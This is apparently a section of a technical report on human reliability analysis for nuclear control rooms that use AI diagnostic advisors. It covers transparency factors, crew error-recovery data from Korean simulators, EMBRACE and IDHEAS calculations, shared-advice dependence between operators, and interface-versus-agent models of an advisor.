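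### What a transparency factor would need

Cheng and colleagues argue that HRA methods for digital control rooms should consider automation transparency because it affects operators' confidence in a system and their understanding of it. To use transparency as a performance influencing factor, an analyst would need levels that an observer can recognize, the failure modes each level affects, and a multiplier with an uncertainty range.

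The most common starting point for levels is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which eight of the 17 reviewed studies used. It distinguishes what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. For the tube rupture advisor, an analyst could turn this into tests on a simulator:

| What the advisor shows | How to test it | Failure mode it should affect |
|---|---|---|
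| The sensors it uses and any that have failed | Fail a radiation monitor and see whether the screen marks it | Detection |
| The readings for and against each diagnosis | Create a contradictory reading and see whether it appears | Understanding |
| What the plant should do next if the diagnosis is right | Isolate the wrong generator and compare the forecast with the simulated levels | Decision-making |

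These links to failure modes are plausible, but nobody has measured them. Recording what is on the screen is safer than recording an SAT level, because Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels, sometimes within one design. Given the results of the third Halden experiment, the analyst should also record where the information appears.

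A fixed transparency level would be easier to assess than one operators can change, because the analyst would know what each crew sees. Plants may lose little by fixing the level, since Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people were no more accurate when they chose their own level than when it was fixed.

The multiplier is the hardest part to obtain. The published effect sizes cannot be used as multipliers because they express differences in units of standard deviation, not as ratios of error probabilities. Suppose people without transparency make errors in 10% of cases. If the standard deviation between people is 5 percentage points, an effect of −0.44 lowers the rate to 7.8%, a multiplier of 0.78. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the same effect lowers the rate to 5.6%, a multiplier of 0.56.

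An analyst who applied one average multiplier to every advisor would also ignore how much systems differ. Rajabiyazdi recommends a prediction interval, which estimates the range of likely effects in a new system instead of the average over past ones. As a hypothetical example, transparency might multiply errors by 0.8 in a typical system, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the multiplier. Then 95% of systems would have a multiplier between 0.3 and 2.1, and transparency would make errors more likely in about a third of all systems.

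### What IDHEAS provides

Xing and colleagues include "system and I&C (instrumentation and control) transparency to personnel" among the IDHEAS-ECA factors that modify the base HEP. The factor has its own table of weights, separate from the one for the human-system interface. Analysts therefore have a specific factor for transparency, which many older methods lack. However, its name refers to the plant's systems and controls, not to advice about them.

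With separate tables, an analyst could count one poor explanation three times, raising the HEP each time. The analyst would need a rule for classifying such problems before rating an advisor. Under such a rule, an explanation in tiny type is an interface problem, a missing explanation is a transparency problem, and a false explanation is misleading information, which belongs to a base PIF.

Like the other IDHEAS factors, transparency affects the HEP only when it is lacking. If an analyst judges that an opaque advisor doubles the probability of failure in understanding, opacity gets a weight of 2. With no base attribute, the HEP for that failure mode is then 0.002 for the opaque advisor and 0.001 for the transparent one. Greater transparency therefore cannot raise the HEP in this calculation.

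### When the explanation supports wrong advice

Experimental evidence suggests that automation transparency may not always help. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic-route problems with AI recommendations. Some were given reasons for the recommendations and others were not. Those given reasons behaved more complacently.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people use an imperfect aid to avoid ship collisions. Participants followed the aid more often and performed better if they knew from the instructions which features of the task it considered. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

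Even if performance improves on average, the rare cases of wrong advice can decide whether the HEP rises or falls. Take the earlier advisor that is right in 98% of ruptures, and suppose that an explanation halves the crew's failures when the advice is right:

| Advisor | Failures when advice is right | Wrong advice followed without recovery | Overall HEP | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.2% | 30% | 0.0080 | 1 |
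| Explanation exposes the advisor's errors | 0.1% | 15% | 0.0040 | 0.5 |
| Explanation makes its errors persuasive | 0.1% | 60% | 0.0130 | 1.6 |

The persuasive explanation improves crew performance in 98% of ruptures but raises the overall HEP by more than 60%. Even a less persuasive explanation would cancel the benefit if it led crews to follow about 35% of wrong advice instead of 30%, because crews make so few errors with right advice that halving them lowers the overall HEP only slightly.

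Whether an explanation exposes an error depends on the source of the error. In Short's two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school because of snow, using a forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without the raw data. In one experiment, forecasts failed because the weather was hard to predict, so the data agreed with the wrong forecast. In the other, the algorithm had miscalculated, so a person who looked at the data could notice the mismatch. Across both experiments, Short found a trend for transparency to help more at the lower reliability, which suggests it may help less with a nuclear advisor that is seldom wrong.

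The same applies to a rupture in generator B. If the radiation monitors work and the model misclassifies their readings, a display of those readings may reveal the mistake. If the monitors have failed, the advisor can display their normal readings as evidence against a rupture. That explanation accurately describes how the advisor reached its conclusion, but it gives the crew another reason to believe a wrong diagnosis. A more useful display would add evidence from other sensors, such as the rising water level in B, especially when that evidence contradicts the top diagnosis.

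Telling operators to be careful may not be enough to prevent errors. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received a prompt whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display. Greater transparency improved accuracy, but the prompts did not.

In IDHEAS, an analyst could represent a persuasive error by removing the penalty for opacity and adding one for misleading information in cases where the advice is wrong. Researchers would still need trials with wrong advice to estimate the size of the effect. To detect a rise from 30% to 60% in how often crews follow wrong advice, with 80% power, they would need about 40 crews with the explanation and 40 without. To detect a fall from 30% to 15%, they would need about 120 in each group. A trial could therefore be large enough to detect a serious harm but too small to justify lowering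 the HEP for transparency.

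## Crew coordination and cross-checking at shared digital displays

Recovery means correcting an error before it does harm. Park and colleagues divide recovery into self-checking, in which operators correct their own errors, and peer-checking, in which a colleague such as the shift supervisor or technical advisor alerts them to an error so that they can correct it. The recovery failure probability is the probability that neither check works in time.

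### What a colleague can see

At an analog panel, an operator closing the steam line valve for generator B walks to a known place and reaches for a particular switch. A colleague across the room can see both movements, and can also notice if nobody goes to the switch. When the supervisor wants a reading, the operator at the panel reads it out, so two people process the value.

At a workstation, an operator closing the wrong valve looks much like one closing the right valve, so colleagues are less able to catch the error by watching. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024), in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators’ Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, explain that designers introduced large shared displays partly to make up for this. Savchenko, Medema and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of mutual awareness in analog vs. Digital control rooms*, argue from literature and expert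 interviews, not measurements, that personal workstations make operators focus on their own screens and interact less.

Digital control rooms also offer new ways to check. *HRA Data for Performance Shaping Factors Reflecting Digital MCR* (Choi, Kim and Park, 2018) reports, from recordings of crews on the APR1400 simulator, that operators could tell from their own screens that a colleague had operated a component, and that several people could follow the same computer-based procedure at once. However, operators sometimes had trouble finding a reading that was not on the large display, which slows checking.

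The supervisors got readings in three ways. Some asked the operators, as in an analog room. Others read the value themselves and then confirmed it with an operator. The rest read it without asking anyone, which saves time but leaves nobody to notice if the supervisor has misread the screen.

### Recovery in the Korean simulator data

The HuREX analysts recorded whether crews recovered from each error. Park and colleagues group the results by kind of task and calculate:

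recovery failure probability = 1 − (recovered errors / all errors)

For information gathering in digital rooms, this gives 1 − 15/27, or 44%. The formula treats every error as one opportunity for recovery.

| Kind of task | Analog: errors recovered | Analog: recovery failure | Digital: errors recovered | Digital: recovery failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 6 of 17 | 65% | 15 of 27 | 44% |
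| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 | 75% | 0 of 1 | 100% |
| Planning and directing the response | 23 of 83 | 72% | 40 of 146 | 73% |
| Carrying out actions | 9 of 20 | 55% | 10 of 77 | 87% |

The 100% recovery failure rate for errors in interpreting the situation in digital rooms is based on a single error. Even if crews normally recovered from 95% of such errors, a sample of one would show a 100% failure rate 5% of the time. The figure is therefore almost no evidence about digital rooms, although Park and colleagues use it to support their conclusion that these errors are the hardest to recover from in both kinds of room.

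The improvement in information gathering could also be due to chance (p = 0.23, Fisher's exact test). The difference in carrying out actions is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), though the test assumes the errors are independent, and one crew may have made several.

Error recovery also changes how digital and analog control rooms compare. Crews in digital rooms made fewer errors overall, but they made more when carrying out actions, with 20.4 per 1,000 tasks compared with 14.3 in analog rooms. If only uncorrected errors are counted, the rates are 17.8 and 7.9, and the ratio of the digital rate to the analog rate rises from about 1.4 to more than 2.

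Park and colleagues suggest that large displays and personal workstations make it easier to find information and therefore to correct a wrong reading. They attribute problems with actions to the extra work of finding and arranging displays. That extra work could explain why operators make more errors, but it is a weaker explanation for why colleagues fail to catch them.

The original analog study offers a better clue. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data*, recorded who started each recovery:

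| Kind of task (analog rooms) | Started by the person who erred | Started by a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 1 | 5 |
| Interpreting the situation | 2 | 0 |
| Planning and directing the response | 6 | 17 |
| Carrying out actions | 0 | 9 |
| Operating something without guidance from the procedure | 6 | 1 |

Colleagues started all nine recoveries from errors in carrying out actions. In eight of these cases, an operator had omitted a simple operation such as closing a valve. A colleague can notice that nobody has gone to the switch at a panel, whereas an omitted action changes nothing on a screen and may leave nothing to notice. This would explain the lower recovery rate in digital rooms, but it remains a guess until someone publishes the same breakdown for those rooms. HuREX already has a field for the person who started the recovery.

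### Other differences between the two data sets

Emergencies made up 18 of the 223 analog sessions and 107 of the 165 digital sessions. Crews have less time to watch each other in an emergency, which could lower the recovery rate in any control room. A larger share of emergencies cannot explain the higher overall error rate in analog rooms, since analog crews had a smaller share.

The digital and analog errors also came from different mixes of tasks. Of the 77 digital errors in carrying out actions, 29 occurred in dynamic manipulation, such as a controlled cooldown, compared with 1 of the 20 analog errors. Such errors may be harder to undo. But even if digital crews recovered from none of those 29, they would have recovered from only 10 of the other 48 (21%), while analog crews recovered from 9 of the other 19 (47%). The mix of tasks therefore does not explain the whole difference in recovery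 rates.

HuREX also leaves out some successful recoveries, because it does not count brief visits to the wrong display as errors. This makes recovery in digital control rooms look worse than it is.

In the analog sessions, recovery took 215 seconds on average, but Kim and colleagues' fitted curve has a median of about 57 seconds and a long tail. Just over half of the recoveries came after the crew had left the step in which the error occurred, so short recordings probably missed some later ones.

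These data still cast doubt on some credits analysts might give. In the earlier comparison with IDHEAS-ECA, crews would have had to correct about 98% of their valve errors to match the method's minimum value. Crews on the same simulator recovered from 13% of execution errors. Longer recordings would raise that figure, but it would have to rise a great deal to reach 98%.

### How EMBRACE gives credit for recovery

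The Korean institute built its own HRA method, EMBRACE (Empirical data-Based crew Reliability Assessment and Cognitive Error analysis), on HuREX data. As Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, the method adds the probability of running out of time to the probability of a cognitive error. The analyst calculates the second part by breaking the procedure into small tasks, adding their error probabilities, adjusting for context and multiplying by the recovery failure probability:

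probability of cognitive error = sum of (task error probabilities × context weight) × recovery failure probability

Park and colleagues describe an earlier use of the method in which the recovery failure probabilities came directly from the counts of errors and recoveries. The 2026 conference slides for *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* instead derive them from traditional rules about dependence, meaning how far the second check is likely to fail for the same reasons as the first:

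| Source of recovery | Assumed dependence | Recovery failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shift change | Zero | 0.016 |
| Obvious cue | Zero | 0.016 |
| Recheck once the plant is stable | Low | 0.05 |
| Technical advisor, 37 minutes | Moderate | 0.14 |
| Technical advisor, 22 minutes | High | 0.5 |
| A later procedure step | High | 0.5 |

Suppose the crew has to close three valves to isolate a ruptured steam generator. EMBRACE gives each simple operation an error probability of 0.00184, so the probability of an error on at least one valve is about 0.0055. The probability of an unrecovered error is 0.0028 if a later procedure step offers the only chance of recovery, and 0.00009 if there is an obvious cue. With the 87% non-recovery rate from the digital simulator data, it would be 0.0048, over 50 times the result with an obvious cue.

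The two kinds of number measure somewhat different things, because the simulator data show how often crews corrected any error during a short session, while an analyst selects a recovery source for an event that may last for hours. Even so, the method takes its error probabilities from observed crews but relies on assumptions for a factor that can change the result this much. The slides also give crew dynamics a weight of 1, so poor teamwork does not change the error probability through that factor, although poor communication doubles it.

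The rules about dependence are much older than EMBRACE. *Characterization of Recovery Human Action Mechanisms in Nuclear Power Plants* traces the usual approach to THERP, which supplies basic error probabilities for checkers and equations for adjusting them. The paper criticizes current analyses for simplifying or omitting the steps people take to recover from a failed action. Those steps differ depending on whether the action failed in the control room or out in the plant.

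### Self-checking by people working alone

To separate self-checking from peer-checking, Park and colleagues turned to SHEEP, the Idaho experiments in which each participant worked alone. Here are the errors that participants corrected:

| Simulator | Students | Licensed operators |
|---|---|---|
| Rancor (simpler) | 6 of 68 (9%) | 12 of 52 (23%) |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | 0 of 82 (0%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |

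Licensed operators corrected more of their errors than students, and both groups corrected fewer on the more complex simulator. Some corrections came within seconds. In a tube rupture on Rancor, one student stopped the feedwater pumps for both steam generators, noticed after five seconds and restarted the pump for the intact one. All three recoveries on the Compact Nuclear Simulator depended on a later step in the procedure. In one, an operator forgot to open the isolation valves for the pressurizer's relief valves and opened them only when a later step referred to them.

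Altogether, participants corrected 21 of 229 errors, or about one in eleven. The Cause-Based Decision Tree, an older HRA method, can multiply an error probability by 0.1 for self-review, which assumes people catch nine in ten of their errors. The gap is wide, although analysts apply that credit to particular situations and the experiments were short. Park and colleagues suggest that such multipliers may need adjusting.

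They also try to infer the effect of peer-checking by comparing these results with those of full crews. If an error survives only when both checks fail, and the two checks are independent, then:

recovery failure for the crew = self-check failure × peer-check failure

For errors in carrying out actions, the probability of failing to catch them was 89% for licensed operators working alone on the Compact Nuclear Simulator and 87% for full crews on the APR1400. Dividing the crew figure by the individual figure gives a peer-check failure probability of 98%, which would mean that colleagues catch almost nothing. But the 89% comes from only nine errors. If one more participant had noticed a mistake, it would have been 78%, and the peer-check failure probability would have been 112%, which is impossible. Using the Rancor figure of 79% instead also gives a result above 100%.

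The experiments used different simulators, procedures and tasks, so dividing one experiment's result by the other's attributes the effects of all these differences to the presence of colleagues. A fair test would have licensed operators work on the same simulator both alone and in crews, with the same planted errors. Recording who starts each recovery would be easier, but it would not show which errors the operator would have caught a moment later without help.

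### Communication in nine digital crews

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of communication quality on team performance*, analysed recordings of nine five-person crews dealing with a tube rupture on the APR1400 simulator. They classified how the supervisor obtained information or gave orders:

| Form | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | The supervisor speaks and nobody replies | 4% |
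| Two-way | An operator replies | 55% |
| Three-way | The supervisor also confirms the reply | 18% |
| Self-confirmation | The supervisor reads the display without asking | 23% |

Crews that used more three-way communication made fewer unsafe acts per procedure step. Few communication-related unsafe acts occurred with three-way exchanges, while a high share involved self-confirmation. The researchers found no trend with experience and took this as support for their focus on communication. But with nine crews, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. Speed could also explain part of the result, because crews in a hurry used the shorter forms of communication and may have made more mistakes for the same reason.

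Three-way communication protects against mishearing a message, but it does not establish whether the message is true. In one example, the supervisor asked whether the control rods were fully inserted. The reactor operator said yes, although three were not, so the crew skipped a step to inject boric acid. If the supervisor had repeated that the rods were in, the exchange would have counted as three-way, but the reading would still have been wrong. Someone had to look at the rods to find the error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some confirmations in their recordings were habitual.

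According to the study, crews recovered from most of their unsafe acts, though it did not analyse recovery. This is hard to reconcile with the HuREX data, in which crews in digital control rooms recovered from only 65 of 251 errors. The two studies may have defined recovery differently, or tube ruptures may give crews more chances to repeat a step.

### Shared displays

A large overview display might restore some of what crews lost when they left the panels. The Halden experiments by Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald tested part of this idea with 25 licensed operators. Each answered up to 30 questions about the state of a simulated plant using the workstation displays, the overview display or both. The overview matched the design of the workstations in the first study and consisted of tiles with different color codes in the second.

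| | Matching overview | Overview with different colors |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 12 | 13 |
| Correct answers | 90% | 86% |
| Average time per answer | 9.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |

The choice of displays made no statistically significant difference to accuracy or speed in either study. With the mismatched overview, accuracy was lowest, though not significantly so, when operators had both sets of displays. The researchers suggest this may reflect mental overload or divided attention. Answers were slower in the second study, probably in part because some of its operators came from boiling-water reactors and took about twice as long as the others on this pressurized-water simulator.

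The operators worked individually, with all the screens they needed already open. The experiments therefore tested how well one person can read a shared display. They did not test whether a crew uses it to catch a colleague's error. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2018 evaluation by Kortschot, Jamieson and Wheeler suggesting that large group displays may not improve awareness, communication or diagnosis as designers expect.

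### When both people have read the same AI advice

Suppose an AI advisor identifies steam generator A as leaking when the leak is in B, and the supervisor confirms the operator's report by reading the same advice on another screen. Neither person has checked the plant's instruments, even if they communicated without error.

THERP's equations give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose one operator accepts 30% of the advisor's wrong diagnoses, and a colleague checking independently would miss 10% of those errors. As in the earlier example, the advisor is wrong in 2% of ruptures, and the crew fails in 0.2% of cases when the advisor is right.

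| Dependence between the two people | Colleague misses the error | Wrong advice that passes both | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 3.0% | 0.0026 |
| Low | 14.5% | 4.4% | 0.0028 |
| Moderate | 23% | 6.9% | 0.0033 |
| High | 55% | 16.5% | 0.0053 |
| Complete | 100% | 30% | 0.0080 |

An independent check by a second person cuts the human error probability (HEP) by about two-thirds. High dependence between the two people lowers that reduction to a third, and complete dependence eliminates it.

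Nobody has measured which dependence level fits two people who share an AI advisor. For successive human failure events, EMBRACE adds 0.5 to the probability of the second failure when the same crew responds to the same cue. Applied by analogy to a colleague who reads the same advice and would otherwise have a 0.1 probability of failure, the formula would give 0.5 + 0.1, or 60%, slightly worse than "high" dependence. It was not made for two people checking one diagnosis, so this result is only a reason to avoid assuming independence.

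The technical advisor's check needs the same caution. EMBRACE lets the analyst assume moderate dependence when the technical advisor has enough time, but an advisor who starts from the AI's diagnosis may depend on it as much as the operators do. A plant could withhold the AI's advice from the advisor until they had reached their own diagnosis. This would preserve a second opinion, but it would cause some delay and occasionally allow an error that correct advice would have prevented.

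Simulator records could show whether a check was independent in several ways:

- **Order.** The second person records a diagnosis before seeing the advice or hearing the colleague's conclusion. Logs of when each workstation displayed the advice can confirm the order.
- **Evidence.** Display logs or eye-tracking show whether the second person consulted something the AI did not use. A second look at a radiation monitor that feeds the AI would not count.
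- **Errors in common.** Researchers give wrong advice and record both people's judgments privately before they talk. If each accepts it 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will accept it in 9% of trials, or about 4 crews out of 40. If both accept it in 10 crews, their errors are clearly linked.

When two operators agree with correct advice, their agreement is weak evidence that the advice influenced them, because two careful people would agree anyway. If they tend to err together when the advice is wrong, the advice is not necessarily the cause, since a confusing accident can mislead two people separately. A comparison group facing the same accident without the advisor would show how often operators err together anyway.

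HuREX could collect part of this evidence during ordinary training. Choi and colleagues added a field that records whether the supervisor reads plant data alone, asks an operator, or reads it and then tells an operator. Adding an option for readings taken from an AI advisor would show how often crews recheck the advice instead of checking the plant. Measuring how often this lets an error through would also require sessions that include wrong advice.

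## Whether an AI advisor is part of the interface or a separate agent

Two people who read the same AI advice may share its errors. Whether an HRA can represent this depends on how the analyst models the advisor. The analyst can treat the advisor as a feature of the control room, like a display, that makes the crew's errors more or less likely, or treat its advice as a separate event, right or wrong, to which the crew responds.

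### One tube rupture, two models

In the interface model, the analyst defines one human failure event, such as failure to isolate the ruptured steam generator, and gives the advisor a weight under one of the PIFs. SPAR-H makes this easy because, as Skogstad and colleagues point out, its interface factor explicitly covers the adequacy of computer software. The analyst then calculates one HEP for the crew.

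In the agent model, an event tree branches first on whether the advisor names the right generator and then on whether the crew isolates the right one. The crew has one HEP for right advice and another for wrong advice. Giving the advisor its own branch does not imply that it resembles a person, since a PRA also has a branch for whether a pump starts.

The advisor described earlier is right in 98% of ruptures. The crew fails in 0.2% of cases when the advice is right and in 30% when it is wrong, so the overall HEP is 0.0080. An analyst using the interface model could choose a weight that gives the same HEP.

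The models differ once a second task relies on the same diagnosis. After isolating one generator, the crew cools the reactor with the others, and a wrong diagnosis would lead it to use the leaking one. Suppose this task has the same error rates, and the crew considers the advice afresh each time:

| Model | Probability that both tasks fail |
|---|---|
| Interface, tasks independent | 0.008 × 0.008 = 0.000064 |
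| Agent, same advice for both tasks | 0.98 × 0.002² + 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018 |

The agent model gives a probability 28 times as high because one wrong diagnosis affects both tasks. An analyst using the interface model could add a general adjustment for dependence, but would have to guess its size. Here the second task fails in about 23% of cases where the first has failed, which is between THERP's "moderate" and "high" dependence levels. Arigi and Bye (2024) note in *Needs for change of human reliability analysis for new advanced reactors* that existing dependency models do not account well for increased automation.

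| Dependency | Interface model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| The display affects how well the crew uses the advice | Yes, through a weight | Yes, in the crew's branches |
| The crew's HEP depends on whether the advice is right | Only as an average | Yes |
| The advisor fails when certain sensors fail | Only as an average | Yes, in the advisor's branch |
| One wrong diagnosis affects several tasks | Only through a general adjustment | Yes |
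| The crew's first opinion changes the advice | No | Only with an extra branch |

An analyst could improve the interface model by calculating one human error probability (HEP) for ruptures with right advice and another for ruptures with wrong advice, then weighting each by the probability of that advice. This is equivalent to using the agent model's tree.

### Bye's argument for existing methods

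Bye suggests that AI may add no new failure modes beyond those of automation, but accepts that digital controls and automation may themselves have created failure modes that the analog control room did not have. Bye's premise is that the human's role matters more than how engineers implement the technology.

Bye's examples give this premise some support. In one from the chemical industry, a machine-learning controller regulated the level of a tank where a conventional controller could not be used. An operator who watches the level and steps in when it drifts has much the same job with either controller. Conversely, similar software can create different roles. Bye describes AI that filters alarms for operators and AI that bypasses the control room and acts on the plant, with operators able to interrupt it. The second makes the operator a supervisor, even if both use the same kind of model.

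The argument also depends on AI leaving operators in a role they already had with automation. This is less certain for a language model, because the operator has to decide what to ask, and the answer may depend on how the question is worded. A poor question would still count as a failure of detection or understanding, so the list of failure modes stays the same, but the analyst has to examine a new operator task, questioning the model.

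Bye also expects people to move from operating to monitoring and reviewing, and doubts whether a generation that has only monitored and reviewed will be able to intervene. An HRA based on today's manual skills could therefore be too optimistic even if it included every failure mode.

Even if both premises hold, the analyst still has to account for the advisor's own errors. Bye leaves open whether to analyse the AI alone or the human and AI as one system. Bye and colleagues repeat a conclusion from earlier Halden experiments, that technology short of full autonomy "cannot be evaluated stand-alone". This is partly right for the tube rupture, because developers can measure the advisor's accuracy without operators, but not how often crews follow its advice.

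*Human Success* (Bye, 2024) comes closer to the agent model. Bye asks whether analysts will define a failure of automation as "failure of the human to detect automation failure", and warns that this would blame people for the machine's faults. Bye suggests identifying the automation's failures and the matching opportunities for people to correct them. In the tube rupture, the analysis would then have one branch for the wrong advice and another for the crew's response.

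### What Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh find missing

Cheng and colleagues argue that current sets of PIFs do not adequately cover automation. They want HRA to consider how much the automation does, how transparent it is and how far operators trust it. Much of their evidence comes from automated cars and ships, so it supports including these factors better than it supports giving them any particular weight for a reactor crew.

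For the amount of automation, they use a ten-level scale that Sheridan and colleagues published in 1978. Four of its levels show what would change in a tube rupture:

| Level | What the software does | If the crew does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests isolating a generator | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Closes the valves if the crew approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Closes the valves unless the crew vetoes this within a set time | The valves close |
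| 7 | Closes the valves, then informs the crew | The valves close |

Suppose the software picks the wrong generator, and 30% of crews agree, 60% object and 10% do not respond in time. The wrong generator is then isolated in 30% of cases at level 5 and in 40% at level 6, where the software acts unless the crew objects. The extra 10% are errors of omission, whereas approving the wrong generator is an error of commission. When the software is right, the level 6 default helps because the valves close even if the crew is too busy to answer.

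Cheng and colleagues are right that the level of automation matters. But a PIF weight changes only how likely a given error is, not what kind of error it is, so the analyst should account for the level of automation when defining the crew's tasks, before choosing any weights.

The claim about transparency is too broad, because Xing and colleagues had already included a transparency factor in IDHEAS-ECA, although they did not design it for advice.

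Cheng and colleagues report that HRA methods cover trust in relation to organizational culture, teamwork and resources but include little about trust in automation. They describe trust in automation as an intervening variable through which reliability and transparency affect what people do. An analyst who assigned separate weights to reliability, transparency and trust could therefore count the same influence more than once.

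A single weight for trust is also a problem because a crew that trusts the advisor more will probably make fewer errors when the advice is right and more when it is wrong. The weight should therefore be below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second. Only the agent model separates the two cases, so the reasons for including trust also support adding a separate branch.

Distrust also carries risks. Cheng and colleagues cite driving research in which people who distrusted the automation were often more vigilant but also more tired, and failed more often when they intervened.

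Bye disagrees with Cheng's team less than it appears, because Bye is writing about the ways people can fail and Cheng's team about the conditions that make failure likely. For example, a crew that follows wrong advice because it trusts the advisor too much has failed in a familiar way, but most methods do not record excessive trust as a reason for failure.

### Phoenix and confidence in information

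Phoenix, an HRA method that Ekanem, Mosleh and Shen described in 2016, comes closest to recording that reason. Mosleh also co-wrote the paper by Cheng's team. Phoenix uses trees to model how a crew responds to the plant and a Bayesian network to link PIFs to the crew's failures. One of its PIFs, "confidence in information", is the team's belief that its information is accurate, valid and credible.

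A Bayesian network can represent trust as an intervening variable without double-counting. In an invented example, 80% of crews have high confidence in the advisor. Crews with high confidence follow 35% of its wrong diagnoses, and the others follow 10%:

0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30

If false alarms reduced the share of confident crews to 40%, the result would be 0.20. The false alarms affect behaviour only through confidence, so the analyst does not need a second weight for them.

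For an AI advisor, the analyst would have to rate confidence in each source separately, because a crew may believe the radiation monitors and doubt the advisor. The network would also need to include whether the advice is right, since high confidence is harmful only when the advice is wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that confidence in information may depend heavily on the automation's reliability and transparency, but provide no data for those links.

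### Can teamwork include software?

Nuclear AI Wiki proposes placing human-AI interaction under the "teamwork" function of IDHEAS, which it considers the most natural place to extend the method. The NRC's review of cognition research, the technical basis for IDHEAS, listed teamwork as the fifth macrocognitive function, but IDHEAS-ECA replaced it with interteam coordination, which covers only work between separate teams.

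An AI advisor does not fit this narrower definition well. Some of the processors for interteam coordination, such as managing information and verifying what the other side has done, have rough equivalents in an advisor. Others would require much more than a ranked list. To maintain a shared understanding, for example, the software would need to represent what the crew believes and intends, and the crew would need to know what the software had taken into account.

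Counting the advisor as a second team would also raise the HEP in the earlier IDHEAS calculation from 0.0086 to 0.0096, however good the advice, because IDHEAS sets a minimum HEP for interteam coordination. Analysts can avoid this increase by treating disagreement with the advisor as a failure of understanding or decision-making.

Some researchers do treat software as a team member. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, apply HRA factors to remote operators who supervise driverless cars. They define a human-autonomy team as people working towards a shared goal with at least one machine that shows some degree of agency, interdependence and proactivity. They then look for machine counterparts to human factors:

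| Factor in a person | Counterpart in the driving software |
|---|---|
| Attention | How the system allocates its computing resources |
| Fatigue or impairment | Degraded sensors, limited memory or power |
| Experience | "System maturity": the data, testing and conditions behind the design |
| Bias | Gaps in training data, weaknesses in algorithms, limits of sensors |
| Risk tolerance | Safety margins and the confidence thresholds that trigger a fallback |

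Matching human factors such as fatigue to machine counterparts such as a degraded sensor could help an analyst work out why an advisor might fail. It does not justify using human error weights for software, because a weight measured on tired people cannot be used to estimate the effect of a degraded sensor. Correa-Jullian and colleagues themselves think that team cohesion and awareness of roles apply mainly to the humans.

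They also do not expect individual vehicles in a fleet to vary as people do. Likewise, advisors running the same software and given the same readings would normally make the same mistake in every control room, whereas one crew may catch an error that another misses. A PRA for a site with several reactors would have to treat the advisors' mistake as one shared failure.

Skogstad and colleagues mention that analysts could use the teamwork factor in Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, if people start to treat AI more like a person than software. In 2024 they thought this sounded like science fiction. The temptation to treat AI this way may be greatest in new reactors where one operator works alone. Arigi and Bye note that such staffing would affect how analysts treat peer-checking. An advisor could look like the missing colleague, but analysts should not give it a colleague's recovery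 credit unless they know how often it detects the operator's errors.

### When operators have to take over

Takeover is a harder test for the interface model because the software does part of the job. Suppose an automatic system isolates the ruptured generator and starts the cooldown while the crew watches. Cheng and colleagues call a takeover passive if the system asks for it and proactive if the crew has to notice the problem itself. The crew can make several kinds of error:

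- It leaves the system in control when it should take over.
- It stops a system that was working correctly.
- It hands control back when the system cannot cope.
- It takes over at the right time but then operates the plant wrongly, because it lost track of events while watching.

An interface weight cannot easily represent these errors, since most of them depend on what the software has just done. With separate branches, the calculation is simple. Suppose the system fails in 2% of ruptures, and asks for help in three-quarters of those cases. The crew fails to take over in 5% of passive cases and 40% of proactive ones, and 10% of crews that do take over then fail at the manual work:

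| Case | Probability of the case | Crew fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| System asks for help | 0.015 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 | 0.0022 |
| System fails silently | 0.005 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.46 | 0.0023 |

Silent failures make up a quarter of the system's failures but slightly more than half of the total. If crews also stopped a working system in 1% of the other ruptures, and then failed at the manual work in 10% of those cases, that would add about 0.0010 to the total.

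These figures leave out the time a crew needs to work out what the plant is doing. In the earlier one-hour example, the median time needed was 30 minutes, and the chance of running out of time was 1.5%. If the system handed over the whole task after 20 minutes, that chance would rise to about 18%. If the crew also needed five more minutes to understand the situation, it would rise to about 34%. Bye's 2024 paper warns against designs that return control at the worst moment and recommends analysing when such handovers happen.

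An advisor that only displays a diagnosis has no control to hand back to the crew. But a crew that has come to approve everything the advisor displays faces much the same problem as a crew in a proactive takeover.

### NuHF-Claw, an advisor that estimates its user's errors

NuHF-Claw is a prototype from Tsinghua University that combines advice with a running estimate of the operator's reliability. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe how it works:

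1. A neural network uses 33 plant readings to diagnose the initial event.
2. A procedure agent finds the matching procedure and maps its steps onto the control-room screens.
3. A "cognitive twin", a computer model of human thinking, simulates the operator to predict workload and how long the steps will take.
4. A risk agent uses a language model and IDHEAS-ECA to estimate the probability of a cognitive error.
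5. A "safety gate" combines the estimates in a Bayesian network. When the estimated risk is low, the software may help with minor screen navigation. When it is high, the software may only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator must approve them.

A single interface weight would not describe this system, because its authority changes from moment to moment and it can fail in at least two ways before the operator responds. It can diagnose the wrong event or underestimate the risk.

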